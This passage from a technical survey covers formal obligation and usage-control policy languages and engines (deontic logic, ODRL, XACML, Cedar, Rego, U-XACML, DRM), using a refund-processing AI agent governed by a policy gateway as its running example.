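- Failing that, the supervisor must suspend the agent's task within one more hour.

With deadlines in hours after the export, the rule is:

export(*x*) ⇒ [O] delete(*x*, 24) ⊗ (notify(48) ∧ delete(*x*, 48)) ⊗ suspend(49)

The symbol [O] marks an obligation. The arrow ⇒ comes from defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. A conclusion holds only if every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion loses to a stronger one (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025, *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*). The company could therefore leave the deletion rule unchanged and add a higher-ranked rule that forbids deletion during an investigation.

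The agent exports a list on Monday at 09:30. Three possible logs give three different results.

| Log | Events after the export | Deletion within 24 hours | Notice and deletion within 48 hours | Suspension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent deletes the list on Monday at 15:00 | Fulfilled | Not in force | Not in force | Full compliance |
| B | Agent notifies the owner on Tuesday at 10:00 and deletes the list at 14:00 | Violated | Fulfilled | Not in force | Compliance by reparation |
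| C | Agent notifies the owner on Tuesday at 10:00 but never deletes the list, and the task is still running on Wednesday at 10:30 | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violation |

A report that gave only "compliant" or "not compliant" would put logs A and B in the same category, and the company would not learn that its agent misses deadlines. The chain also has a flaw, because if the supervisor had suspended the task on Wednesday at 10:00, log C would count as compliance by reparation even though the list would still be on the disk. Suspension limits further damage but does nothing for the customers on the list, so the duty to delete should also persist until somebody fulfils it.

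### Duties, consequences and remedies in ODRL

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) began in digital rights management and is now commonly used for policies that accompany shared data. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published version 2.2 in 2018. *ODRL Information Model 2.2* defines a duty as an obligation to perform an action, and a duty can have four roles.

| Role | What it belongs to | Example in the standard |
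|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The policy as a whole | A person must pay an organization €500 |
| Duty | A permission | A listener must pay €5 before playing a song |
| Consequence | An obligation or duty that somebody has failed to fulfil | Failure to delete a document also requires a payment of €10 to a charity |
| Remedy | A prohibition that somebody has broken | An organization that indexes a dataset must anonymize it |

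A consequence adds to the original duty instead of replacing it. In log B, the agent would owe the data owner a notice and would still have to delete the list. This avoids the flaw in the ⊗ chain, but the agent can no longer meet Tuesday's deadline. The standard recommends that implementers provide some way to relax a deadline in such cases but does not specify how. One system could therefore accept the deletion at 14:00 while another reported a permanent violation.

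ODRL cannot express the suspension, because a consequence may not have a consequence of its own. The company also cannot list the suspension alongside the notice. All the consequences of a failure apply together, so the supervisor would have to suspend the task even if the agent had notified the owner and deleted the list.

### Gaps in ODRL's evaluation rules

The standard defines its terms in prose, so readers can disagree about what a policy requires. *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2*, a paper by Bonatti, Fornara and Harth for a W3C workshop in July 2026, lists seven such problems.

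The most serious of these problems for usage control concerns duties that fall due after a use. The ODRL standard describes a permission's duty as a precondition, much like a pre-obligation in UCON_ABC. Bonatti and colleagues conclude that, under this reading, ODRL cannot model a rule that allows an organization to collect personal data but requires it to delete them within a month. The standard might instead mean that the party with the duty only has to agree to it beforehand, but it does not define such an agreement. Fornara and Colombetti (2018) had already extended ODRL with conditional obligations and used a rule engine to work out the state of each obligation as events occurred.

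The standard also leaves open whether one payment covers every later play of a song or only the next one. If a duty has several bearers, the standard does not specify whether they must act together, each must act separately, or one can act for all. A duty may require an action that another organization's policy forbids, such as a payment that the listener's bank refuses.

Even a short constraint can change the answer. Suppose a listener's permission to play a song comes with a duty to pay €5, and that duty has the constraint "Sunday".

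| Meaning of "Sunday" | Plays on Tuesday without paying | Plays on Sunday without paying | Pays on Wednesday, plays on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only playing on a Sunday requires payment | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| The playing must be on a Sunday, after payment | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| The payment must be on a Sunday | Refused | Refused | Refused |

W3C's *formal semantics*, a draft by a community group, uses the meaning in the top row. Bonatti and colleagues derived the middle row's definition from the standard's wording, and they mention the bottom row as another possibility. The W3C draft describes what an *evaluator*, a program that applies ODRL policies, should take as input and how it should treat permissions and prohibitions. The section on the evaluator's report is still unwritten.

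### Policies as database queries

*Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) defines the meaning of a policy by translating it into a database query. The database holds a table of events, each with a time, an action, an actor and an object. The query searches for an event that no permission covers, an event that matches a prohibition, or an obligation that no event fulfils.

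For an obligation with deadline *t* and a consequence, the query reports a violation unless one of these is true:

- Some event fulfils the obligation by *t*.
- Some event fulfils the obligation late, and some event at or after *t* fulfils the consequence.

If the obligation is to delete the list by Tuesday at 09:30 and the consequence is to notify the owner, logs A and B comply and log C does not. Under this definition, a notice sent on Tuesday at 09:00 would be too early to count as the consequence. But the definition omits the 48-hour deadline for late deletion, so an agent that deleted the list a year later would comply unless the company added that deadline to the consequence.

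Queries also make it possible to compare two policies before any data is shared. For example, a contractor's offer to delete a list within 12 hours meets a provider's demand for deletion within 24 hours, but an offer to delete it within 48 hours does not. Salas and colleagues proved that comparing policies rule by rule gives the right answer if the policies have no consequences, remedies or duties attached to permissions. Hilty and colleagues had earlier faced a harder version of the problem when they translated OSL policies into an early version of ODRL. Their translator recognized only fixed patterns, and deciding whether two OSL formulas have the same meaning is PSPACE-hard.

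Salas and colleagues report that Slabbinck and colleagues have published an evaluator and a test suite for evaluators based on the W3C draft, but that the evaluator is incomplete because the draft is incomplete.

### Checking a log, a live run and a design

The query definition works for a finished log but not for a run in progress. It treats any event missing from the table as one that did not happen, and it ignores the current time. At noon on Monday the table contains an export and no deletion, so the query reports a violation, although the agent has more than 21 hours left. A live monitor needs access to the current time and must be able to return "pending". In log B, the deletion is pending on Monday. At noon on Tuesday, the agent has violated the 24-hour duty and the reparation is pending. At 14:00 the run becomes compliant by reparation. Whether the monitor can also prevent a violation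 depends on which events it controls.

Checking a process *design* means checking every run that the design allows. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) describes Regorous, a checker that uses a method by Governatori and Sadiq. Regorous generates a possible run and goes through it one task at a time:

1. It adds the effects of the task to the facts accumulated so far.
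2. It works out which obligations these facts bring into force, and adds them to those carried over from earlier tasks.
3. It determines which obligations the run has fulfilled or violated and which are pending, and whether the run has compensated for any violations.

The design is compliant only if every run fulfils its obligations or compensates for violating them. A process with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 1,048,576 possible runs, and one with ten tasks that can happen in any order has 3,628,800.

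According to *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020), checking full compliance is coNP-complete in general, so, as with weak accountability, nobody knows a fast algorithm for it. Full compliance means that every run of the process complies, with or without reparations, and the hard part is proving that no bad run exists. The paper gives a method that takes polynomial time if the process has no loops, its branches are properly nested, and each element of an obligation is a single fact or its negation. The requirement to "notify the owner and delete the list" breaks the last condition as written. Reducing the number of rules would not remove the difficulty, since *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) shows that even one unconditional obligation makes the problem coNP-complete if the language used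 to express it is expressive enough.

A design check also requires a fixed process to analyze. If a language model chooses the refund agent's next step as it goes along, the company must rely on live monitoring and logs, but it can still check the policy itself. Such a check could find, for example, that nobody can comply with both a rule to delete each list within 24 hours and a rule to keep it for 30 days. *Formal Analyses of Usage Control Policies*, by Pretschner, Rüesch and colleagues, presents tools that detect policies nobody can satisfy and test whether a given mechanism can enforce a policy.

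### Translating written rules with language models

Someone has to translate regulations and contracts into these formulas. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages a day. They tested whether language models could do this work, using part of Australia's consumer protection code for telecommunications. They divided the text into 22 passages, gave the models instructions and three worked examples, and compared the output with an expert translation containing 52 rules. A rule counted as a full match if its premises and conclusion both meant the same as the expert's.

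| Method | Rules produced | Full matches | Share of the model's rules that matched | Share of the expert's rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o with extra training on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

Even the best methods missed about three in ten of the expert's rules. The models usually got the conclusion right and made more mistakes in the premises, such as joining two conditions with "and" where the law had "or". They also failed to connect cross-references. When one clause depended on compliance with another, the models created a suitable term for that compliance but did not use it when translating the other clause.

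Some of the mismatches were defensible rules that the models produced and the expert had left out. Human coders also disagree with each other. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated parts of Australia's copyright law. After the coders had agreed on a shared vocabulary, only 26% to 53% of their rules matched in meaning. An expert translation is therefore one interpretation among several, and a company would need a lawyer to approve the final version whether a person or a model wrote the first draft.

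The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test also gives little evidence about deadlines and reparations. The instructions allowed each rule only one conclusion, which excludes a chain like the one for the exported list. One term the models produced, acknowledgeImmediately(X), puts the time limit inside a name, where a monitor cannot compare it with a clock.

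## Obligations and advice in XACML and other policy engines

A formal language can define the refund agent's duties, but the gateway also needs a signal at the time of a refund that a duty has arisen. The eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) provides this signal by returning obligations with the decision. The standards organization OASIS published version 3.0 in 2013 and the corrected text, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01*, in 2017.

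An obligation in XACML is narrower than one in UCON_ABC. OASIS defines it as an operation that the PEP should perform along with enforcing a decision. The gateway is the PEP, so the obligation always falls on the gateway. "Notify the supervisor" means the gateway sends the message, whatever the agent does.

### From a rule to the gateway

An XACML policy is a tree. Rules sit inside policies, and policies inside policy sets. Each rule has an effect, Permit or Deny, and a *combining algorithm* at each level turns several results into one. A rule, policy or policy set can carry an *obligation expression*, which has three parts:

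- an identifier, such as notify-supervisor
- a field called FulfillOn, which holds the decision (Permit or Deny) that triggers the obligation
- arguments, such as the amount of the refund, which the PDP works out from the request

Suppose the company writes one rule that permits refunds below $200 and another that permits larger ones and carries the notification. The agent asks to refund $200:

1. The gateway sends the PDP the agent's identity, the customer's account, the action and the amount.
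2. The PDP finds that the rule for larger refunds applies and gives Permit. This matches FulfillOn, so the PDP fills in the arguments.
3. The PDP passes the obligation up the tree, keeping it only if the result at each level is also Permit.
4. It returns the final decision with the obligations that remain.

If a company-wide policy forbids all refunds during a fraud investigation, the final decision is Deny. The response then omits the notification and includes any obligations attached to the denial, such as alerting the security team.

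The PDP can also omit obligations by accident. Suppose a third rule permits any refund that the finance director has approved, with no obligation. An approved $200 refund then satisfies both this rule and the notification rule. Under the permit-overrides algorithm, the PDP can stop at the first Permit, so the supervisor may be notified only if the PDP reaches the notification rule first. When such uncertainty is unacceptable, OASIS recommends an algorithm with a fixed order, but an order that puts the third rule first could omit the notification every time. Deny-overrides is safer here because the PDP must check every rule before it can return Permit, so it collects the obligations of all the rules that permit the refund.

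Even deny-overrides can lose the notification. If the PDP gets an error when it looks up the supervisor's address for the obligation, the rule's result becomes Indeterminate, XACML's value for an error. The finance director's rule still gives Permit, so deny-overrides returns Permit without the notification. The company can avoid both problems by putting all these rules in a policy that applies only to refunds of $200 or more, and attaching the obligation to the policy instead of to one rule.

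### What the gateway must do with the answer

With data types and other details left out, the response to the $200 request looks like this:

```
<Result>
  <Decision>Permit</Decision>
  <Obligations>
    <Obligation ObligationId="notify-supervisor">
      <AttributeAssignment AttributeId="account">C-1042</AttributeAssignment>
      <AttributeAssignment AttributeId="amount">200</AttributeAssignment>
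    </Obligation>
  </Obligations>
</Result>
```

A PEP that receives this may normally allow the refund only if "it understands and it can and will discharge those obligations". A gateway that isn't programmed to handle notify-supervisor must therefore refuse the refund. But OASIS defines three kinds of PEP, which handle failures differently.

| Answer from the PDP | Base PEP | Deny-biased PEP | Permit-biased PEP |
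|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, and the PEP can and will fulfil any obligations | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Permit, with an obligation the PEP doesn't understand or can't fulfil | Must not allow | Refuses | Allows |
| Deny, and the PEP can and will fulfil any obligations | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Deny, with an obligation the PEP doesn't understand or can't fulfil | No defined result | Refuses | Allows |
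| Indeterminate, or no policy applies | No defined result | Refuses | Allows |

In the fourth row, which is the strangest case, the text permits a base PEP to refuse only if it can fulfil the obligations that come with the refusal, and provides no alternative if it can't. A permit-biased PEP lets the request through in that case, so if a denial carries a duty to alert the security team, an attacker would gain access by disabling the alert system.

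The standard's introductory material says that every conforming PEP must deny access unless it can discharge all the obligations, but the binding rules don't require this of a permit-biased PEP. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU-T) version, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024), keeps all three kinds of PEP. For payments, the company should choose a deny-biased gateway.

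### When the notification service is down

Suppose the agent asks for the $200 refund at 09:20, while the service that delivers messages to the supervisor is down. The gateway is deny-biased and understands the obligation, so the refund depends on whether the gateway "can and will" notify her. The standard doesn't define how a PEP decides this, so the result depends on the gateway's design.

The gateway could notify the supervisor before it pays the refund. This follows the order in XACML's data-flow model, where the policy enforcement point (PEP) fulfils the obligations before it permits access. If the message fails, the gateway refuses the refund, and the customer waits for her money because of a fault in the messaging system. If the message succeeds but the payment fails, the supervisor has a report of a refund that never happened.

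The gateway can write the message to a queue that survives a crash, pay the refund, and keep trying to deliver the message until 10:20. This suits the company's rule, which allows an hour. But if the service doesn't recover in time, the gateway will have paid the refund without fulfilling the duty.

If the payment is made first and the gateway crashes before sending the notification, the message is lost, and the company may never find out that it owed one.

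The standard would allow a permit-biased gateway to pay the refund without notifying anyone. It also allows a deny-biased gateway to resubmit the request later, although the agent's remaining budget may have changed by then.

### What the standard leaves open

XACML 3.0 has no standard list of obligations. OASIS notes that whoever writes the policy and whoever runs the PEP must agree on what each identifier means. So before the company moves its refund policy to another supplier's gateway, it must check that the new gateway supports notify-supervisor and interprets its arguments the same way.

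XACML also leaves the timing of obligations unclear. The data-flow model puts the obligation before access, but that part of the standard isn't binding, and the definition's phrase "in conjunction with" doesn't settle whether a later action counts. An obligation has no field for a deadline. A policy writer can add one as an argument, and XACML's time functions can calculate 10:20 from 09:20, but a gateway enforces the deadline only if its developers programmed it to.

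The core standard also does not provide for tracking duties. It does not define a list of outstanding duties for the PDP, a message for a PEP to report that it has fulfilled one, or a form of evidence that it has done so. The "overdue" attribute described earlier would therefore have to come from a separate database that records each duty.

The answer to the export request at 09:30 can include an obligation to delete the exported list by 09:30 the next day. If the gateway accepts the obligation, it releases the list, and the deletion then depends on the gateway's own programming. The XACML standard covers one request and one answer, though researchers have extended it with checks during use.

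### Advice

XACML also has *advice*, which takes the same form as an obligation but can be safely ignored by the PEP. For example, when the gateway refuses the $180 refund at 09:40, the advice could be that $150 of the budget remains. If the gateway recognizes the advice, it can pass this on so that the agent doesn't keep repeating the request. Otherwise, it just refuses the refund.

Advice is useful when a company introduces a new duty. If the company adds an obligation to a central policy, every deny-biased gateway that lacks the code to fulfil it will start refusing the requests it applies to. The company could issue the duty as advice first and turn it into an obligation once all its gateways support it.

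However, only the PEP is free to ignore advice. When the PDP evaluates a policy, it treats an error in an advice argument just like an error in an obligation. The whole rule becomes Indeterminate, so badly written advice can block a refund.

### What the 2026 draft changes

In OASIS's *Help Guide the Next Generation of XACML*, the committee responsible for XACML set out to modernize and simplify the language and to end its dependence on XML, the text format in the example above. OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026) list only three voting members. A draft dated the next day moves the language's core into OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026). The name XACML now refers only to the XML form, which OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) defines. OASIS's *JSON Representation of ACAL Version 1.0 (JACAL)*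 (2026) covers JSON, a format more common in current software.

The draft merges obligations and advice into one construct, the *notice*. A notice is an obligation only if its IsObligation field is true, and the default is false. If a policy writer forgets the field, the notice is advice, and a gateway may ignore a duty that the company meant to be binding. XACML 3.0 had separate elements for obligations and advice, so the writer had to choose between them.

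Notices can also have their own conditions. The company could replace its separate rules for small and large refunds with one rule and attach a notice that applies only to amounts of $200 or more. The field that links a notice to Permit or Deny is optional, and without it the notice can accompany either decision.

The draft adds a requirement that each notice in a result have a different identifier, but its rules for collecting notices don't cover the case where two policies both issue notify-supervisor with different arguments. If the PDP kept only one, the supervisor could miss information that the other policy required.

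The larger gaps remain. OASIS still defines no standard obligations, keeps the "can and will discharge" test and adds no deadline field to notices.

### Cedar, Rego and AuthZEN

Newer policy tools have no counterpart to XACML's obligations, although each lets developers build something similar.

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, returns Allow or Deny, with the identifiers of the policies that determined the answer and a list of any errors. Policy writers can attach annotations, which are labels that the engine ignores when it evaluates a request:

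```
@duty("notify-supervisor")
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount >= 200 };
```

The gateway can look up the label by the policy's identifier and then send the message. The label is fixed text, so the gateway has to supply the amount and the account.

Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose engine that evaluates policies written in the Rego language. A Rego policy can return any JSON data, so the company's policy could return an object with "allow": true and a list of duties with arguments and deadlines. This is more flexible than Cedar's labels, but the company has to define the format itself. A gateway that reads only the "allow" field will pay the refund without carrying out the duties.

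AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, has defined a common interface between PEPs and PDPs. The PDP's response contains a true-or-false decision and an optional "context" object, which can carry obligations or advice. The interface standardizes where obligations and advice go in the response, but not what they mean.

| System | Where a duty can appear | Must a PEP refuse if it doesn't understand the duty? |
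|---|---|---|
| XACML 3.0 | A list of obligations with arguments | Yes, unless it is permit-biased |
| Cedar | An annotation on a policy that determined the decision | No such rule |
| Rego | Any field the policy writer chooses | No such rule |
| AuthZEN | The optional context object | No such rule |

The last column matters more than the format. Any of these answers can carry the same information, but outside XACML a company has to write its own rule that a gateway must refuse access when it can't handle an obligation. Many developers put the notification in the application's code rather than in the policy language, as Casbin's users do with obligations.

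### Whether obligations belong in a decision engine

One reason to leave obligations out of a policy engine is that they would complicate it. The engine calculates an answer from a request and some data and retains neither, which makes it fast, easy to test and easy to copy across many servers. A duty with a deadline needs a lasting record, a clock, retries and permission to act. Building these into the PDP could also allow a fault in a messaging service to disrupt access control. Another reason is that obligations may give false assurance, because an administrator who reads "notify the supervisor" in a policy may assume that the message always arrives.

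Most of these objections concern performing and tracking a duty. An engine that only returns a duty as data needs no memory and can still give the same answer to the same request. The objection about false assurance is harder to dismiss, because XACML's answer describes a duty but provides no way to confirm that anyone fulfilled it.

If the engine doesn't return duties, the company has to keep the $200 threshold in its applications. When the company lowers the threshold to $100, it must change every program that pays refunds, and may miss one. The gateway must also receive the duty before it pays, because it can't refuse the refund afterwards.

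The company would do best to let the policy engine determine which duties arise and have a separate service carry them out. Before paying the $200 refund, the gateway would store the notification and its 10:20 deadline with that service, and refuse the refund if it couldn't store them. The service would send the message and keep the receipt. A messaging outage would then delay the notification without blocking the refund, and the company would still have a record that the notification was due.

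## Usage control engines built on XACML

A PDP that follows the XACML standard keeps no record of a request after answering it, so it has no list of the uses in progress. When the supervisor closes the refund task at 11:00, nothing prompts the PDP to check the policy again. Stopping the agent requires four additions: policies that mark which tests apply during a use, a record of current sessions, a source of up-to-date attribute values, and a way to signal the PEP to end the use.

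In 2010, Colombo, Lazouski, Martinelli and Mori proposed U-XACML, a language for such policies, and some of them later built engines for it. They applied these engines mainly to cloud computing, where customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on the provider's hardware. *Usage Control on Cloud systems* (Carniani, D'Arenzo and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who rents a machine for a three-year project. Once the machine is running, he connects to it directly, so the provider receives no further requests that it could refuse.

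### Marking when a rule applies

U-XACML keeps XACML's rules and combining algorithms and adds a few elements. *Access and Usage Control in Grid* (Lazouski, 2011) describes these additions in detail.

| Addition | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DecisionTime | Whether a test or obligation applies before the use (pre) or during it (on); obligations can also apply afterwards (post) | The task must be open while the agent reads |
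| AttrUpdate | A change to an attribute | Subtract the refund from the budget |
| UpdateTime | Whether the update happens before, during or after the use | Before the refund |
| TriggerOn | What sets off an obligation or update during the use | Warn a customer when her credit runs low |

With the test itself in shorthand, the refund company's rule for reading records needs two conditions:

```
<Condition DecisionTime="pre"> task-status = open </Condition>
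<Condition DecisionTime="on">  task-status = open </Condition>
```

The condition for starting use can also differ from the condition for continuing it. In one of Carniani and colleagues' policies, a customer can start a virtual machine only if she has no unpaid monthly fees, but the provider suspends a running machine only when she owes two fees.

*A Prototype for Enforcing Usage Control Policies Based on XACML* (Lazouski, Martinelli and Mori, 2012) argues that administrators can convert an existing policy with little effort by adding DecisionTime="on" to the conditions that must stay true during use. The edit is small, but the company also needs a source of up-to-date values for each of those conditions and a PEP that can interrupt a use, and both may require new software.

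### Repeating the check with an ordinary PDP

Lazouski and colleagues' prototype translates each U-XACML policy into five ordinary XACML policies so that it can use an existing PDP. One policy covers the initial request. The other four cover checks during use, updates and obligations during use, what happens after a revocation, and what happens after use ends normally.

An obligation can make the PEP repeat the check during use. As long as the policy holds, the PDP returns Permit with a "call-me-back" obligation, which requires the PEP to request another decision. When the policy no longer holds, the PDP omits this obligation. The method needs no change to the PDP, but every PEP must repeat the check, and the obligation may reveal confidential details of the policy to the PEP. Lazouski and colleagues therefore moved this task to a new component, the *usage monitor*, which fetches attribute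 values and requests a new decision only if a value has changed.

They also proposed a separate policy for when to fetch each attribute, since a user's reputation might need refreshing less often than her account balance. The prototype could not yet evaluate such policies, so it fetched all attributes at a fixed interval, such as every 10 seconds.

### The session manager and its messages

Carniani and colleagues' engine has one *session manager*, whereas the 2012 prototype had a separate monitor for each session. The session manager stores each session's request and status (pending, active, revoked or ended) in a database. A *context handler* coordinates the work, and *policy information points* (PIPs) connect the engine to its attribute sources. Each PIP can retrieve an attribute, update it, or subscribe to changes in it. If a source doesn't offer subscriptions, the PIP polls it and reports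 any change.

The PEP and the engine exchange six messages.

| Message | Sender | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| tryaccess | PEP | The subject wants to start a use |
| permitaccess | Engine | The use may start |
| denyaccess | Engine | The use may not start |
| startaccess | PEP | The use has started |
| endaccess | PEP | The subject has finished |
| revokeaccess | Engine | The PEP must stop the use |

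In Zhang and colleagues' model, a session enters the accessing state as soon as the system permits it. A virtual machine takes time to start, so Carniani and colleagues added a startaccess message. The session is pending until this message arrives. The engine then subscribes to the relevant attributes and immediately evaluates the ongoing tests, which catches any change since it gave permission.

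Support for post-obligations remains weak. In the 2012 workflow, the engine destroys the session's monitor when the use ends and then sends any post-obligations to the PEP. The refund agent's export ends within seconds, so the duty to delete the list within 24 hours would again depend on the gateway's own programming.

### From a closed task to a stopped read

If the refund company used Carniani and colleagues' engine, closing the task at 11:00 would set off these steps:

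1. The PIP connected to the task system reports the new status to the context handler.
2. The context handler asks the session manager which active sessions the change could affect, and receives the agent's read.
3. It fetches the part of the policy that applies during use.
4. It retrieves the current values of all the attributes in that part.
5. It sends these to the PDP, which finds that the policy no longer holds.
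6. It makes any attribute updates that the policy requires after a revocation.
7. It sends revokeaccess to the gateway, which stops the read.
8. It cancels the session's subscriptions.
9. The session manager changes the session's status to revoked.

Step 6 comes before step 7, so an update that records the time of revocation gives a time slightly before the agent stopped. The PEP also needs a suitable way to stop each kind of use. Carniani and colleagues connected their engine to OpenNebula, an open-source program for running clouds, and had the PEP suspend a virtual machine instead of deleting it. The provider can then restart the machine briefly so its owner can recover her data.

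### Measurements

Lazouski and colleagues tested the 2012 prototype on a server with a dual-core 3.16 GHz processor and 3.4 GB of memory. It could start 47 sessions per second, including each session's first check during use. They then revoked one session while between 100 and 1,300 others were running. The revocation time rose slowly with the number of sessions.

The measurement started when the PIP returned the value that violated the policy, so it leaves out the wait for the next fetch. With fetches every 10 seconds, that wait averages 5 seconds, more than 200 times as long as it took to start a session. A faster PDP would therefore do little to shorten the time that access continues after an attribute changes to a value that violates the policy.

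In another test, every session depended on one attribute, whose value changed from good to bad. The time between the first and last revocation grew in proportion to the number of sessions. If many agents were working on one refund task, some would keep their access noticeably longer than others after the task closed. Separate monitors also create unnecessary traffic. If 1,300 monitors each fetch their attributes every 10 seconds, the sources receive 130 rounds of queries per second even when nothing changes. Subscriptions avoid most of these queries.

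### Custom phases in UCON+

U-XACML divides every use into the same three phases: before, during and after. Hariri (2024), in *Extensible Model and Policy Engine for Usage Control and Policy-Based Governance*, argues that this is too rigid for some applications. A company that manages personal data, for example, may need different rules for collecting, keeping, processing and destroying it. He presents UCON+, a model in which designers define their own phases, and an engine that uses three kinds of policy:

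- An *access control policy* decides whether to allow the use.
- A *lifecycle transition policy* determines which phase comes next.
- A *context transformation policy* prepares attribute values before the engine relies on them.

The last kind addresses a gap in UCON, which lets attributes change but provides no way to govern values from outside parties. Dimitrakos, Dilshener and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Aware Continuous Authorization for Zero Trust in Consumer Internet of Things*, had earlier added formulas for calculating trust levels to the authorization rules for smart homes.

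The refund company could use custom phases to keep the exported list under the engine's control. The list could have its own session, with the phases "in use", "due for deletion" and "deleted". The engine would then still have a record of the list at 09:30 the next day, although some component would still need the power to delete it. Hariri's prototypes use the engine for data exchange, smart vehicles and other industrial purposes, which shows that one engine can run quite different lifecycles.

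### Specifying what the engine should do

According to Schöpp, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying a Usage Control System*, the XACML standard specifies the behaviour of ordinary attribute-based policies well enough, but changing attributes make the intended behaviour of a usage control system much harder to pin down. They found difficulties in three areas, each of which could arise in the engines described above:

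- *Continuous control.* Suppose the supervisor closes the task and reopens it a second later. If the engine retrieves the current status only after the reopening, it finds the task open and lets the read continue, although the rule says that reading stops when the task closes.
- *Obligations.* One of Lazouski and colleagues' policies requires a warning every 30 minutes while a customer's balance is low. If the engine evaluates the policy several times in half an hour, it has to work out whether each warning the PDP returns is a new duty or a repetition.
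- *Concurrency.* Two attributes may change at almost the same time and start two evaluations of one session. If both lead to revocation and the policy lowers the user's reputation after a revocation, the engine might lower it twice.

Schöpp and colleagues specified UCON+ and outlined an implementation in Answer Set Programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. Developers can test an engine against a specification that a computer can run, which is particularly useful where a prose description is ambiguous.

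### What developers can use now

The casbin-ucon extension adds usage control to Casbin, the access control library. According to Casbin's *Usage Control (UCON)*, the extension creates sessions, checks conditions and obligations, monitors a session after it starts, and records why it stopped. Attributes can change during a session.

In the documentation's example, the application supplies the attribute values itself and checks every 200 milliseconds whether the session is still active. If the session has stopped, the application must close the connection or end the work. A refund gateway that did neither would keep sending pages to the agent. The documentation also advises developers to make attribute updates atomic and warns that obligations may need a separate monitoring system.

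*Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* reports that UCON still has no standard policy language or reference implementation, and attributes UCON's limited use in industry to this. A company that adopts one of these engines may therefore have to rewrite its policies if it later changes supplier.

### When part of the engine fails

The most dangerous failure is a lost revokeaccess message. In Carniani and colleagues' workflow, the engine sends the message, cancels its subscriptions and marks the session as revoked without waiting for the gateway to confirm that the use has stopped. If the message never arrives, the agent keeps reading and the engine no longer monitors it. The engine should keep the session active and repeat the message until the gateway confirms. The gateway should also stop the read if it loses contact with the engine for a set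 time, such as 30 seconds. A lost startaccess message is nearly as harmful, because the session stays pending and the engine never begins the ongoing checks. The gateway can prevent this by withholding the first page until the engine acknowledges the message.

An attribute source that goes offline sends no notices, so nothing triggers a new policy check in an engine that relies on subscriptions. If the engine polls, the failed query may lead the PDP to return Indeterminate. Read literally, the 2012 workflow would then let the agent continue, because it stops a session only when the PDP returns Deny. Carniani and colleagues' rule is safer because it lets a use continue only if the policy is satisfied. To avoid stopping every agent during a brief fault, the company could allow a short grace period after the last confirmed value. It could choose the length using a method from Lazouski's thesis,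 which estimates the probability that an attribute has changed unseen and now violates the policy.

Carniani and colleagues' session manager keeps its records through a crash and resumes the sessions when it restarts. But if it is down from 10:55 to 11:05 and the task closes at 11:00, it misses the notice, which the task system may not repeat. After restarting, the engine must therefore renew its subscriptions and check every active session once, without waiting for a change. It may also have missed the end of a use. If the agent finished reading at 10:57, the session would still be listed as active and count towards any limit on simultaneous uses. The engine could correct this by querying the gateway for the uses still in progress.

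Two sessions that update the same attribute can overwrite each other's changes, as the two sub-agents did with the refund budget. Carniani and colleagues describe the same race between cloud providers that share a limit on each customer's virtual machines. They solve it by locking the attributes. Because a decision may need several attributes, every engine must lock them in the same order. Otherwise, two decisions could each hold a lock the other needs, and neither would finish. Locks can also delay a revocation. If a policy tests both the task status and the budget, the check that should stop the agent at 11:00 has to wait for any refund decision that has locked the budget.

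## Digital rights management, data spaces and control on another party's machine

The refund company can stop its agent from reading a record because the company runs the gateway and the database behind it. Suppose the agent sends its exported list to a contractor, who will phone the customers. The list is now a file on the contractor's computer, and the contractor's requests to read, copy or delete it don't go through the company's gateway.

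Publishers faced this problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to sell books and music over the internet without letting every buyer give away perfect copies. They turned to *digital rights management* (DRM), which puts what Park and Sandhu call a client-side reference monitor on the customer's device. Publishers need to control the copy because it is the product they sell. Park and Sandhu point out that many providers don't need such a monitor. A bank, for example, can let a customer save and edit her statement, because only the bank's own records affect her balance.

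### Protected containers

*The DigiBox* (Sibert, Bernstein and Van Wie, 1995) describes an early design. A DigiBox is an encrypted container for content and the rules that govern it, such as a price for each use or a duty to report usage. The content and its rules can travel separately. For example, a customer might receive a song with one set of rules and later a second container with a discount for the same song. If she has a song but no rules for it, she can't play it.

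The key that opens the container has two parts:

*K* = *A* ⊕ *B*

The operation ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ, so 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100. Part *A* arrives encrypted in the container, and part *B* is in protected storage on the customer's device. A thief who learns only one part can't work out *K*. But the device must combine both parts whenever the customer plays the song, so she then has everything needed to open the container.

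Sibert and colleagues acknowledged that the system's security was limited by how well the device resisted tampering. They preferred a sealed hardware unit with its own processor, memory and key storage, which few computers then had. They thought software alone would be enough for cheap content and for sales between businesses, where they expected less fraud and sellers could tolerate some.

### Rights languages

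A monitor on the customer's device needs rules it can interpret without contacting the publisher. *Shifting the Possible* (Stefik, 1996) described a language for such rules, developed at Xerox, with sixteen kinds of right, including rights to play, print, copy, transfer or lend a work and to extract parts of it for a new one.

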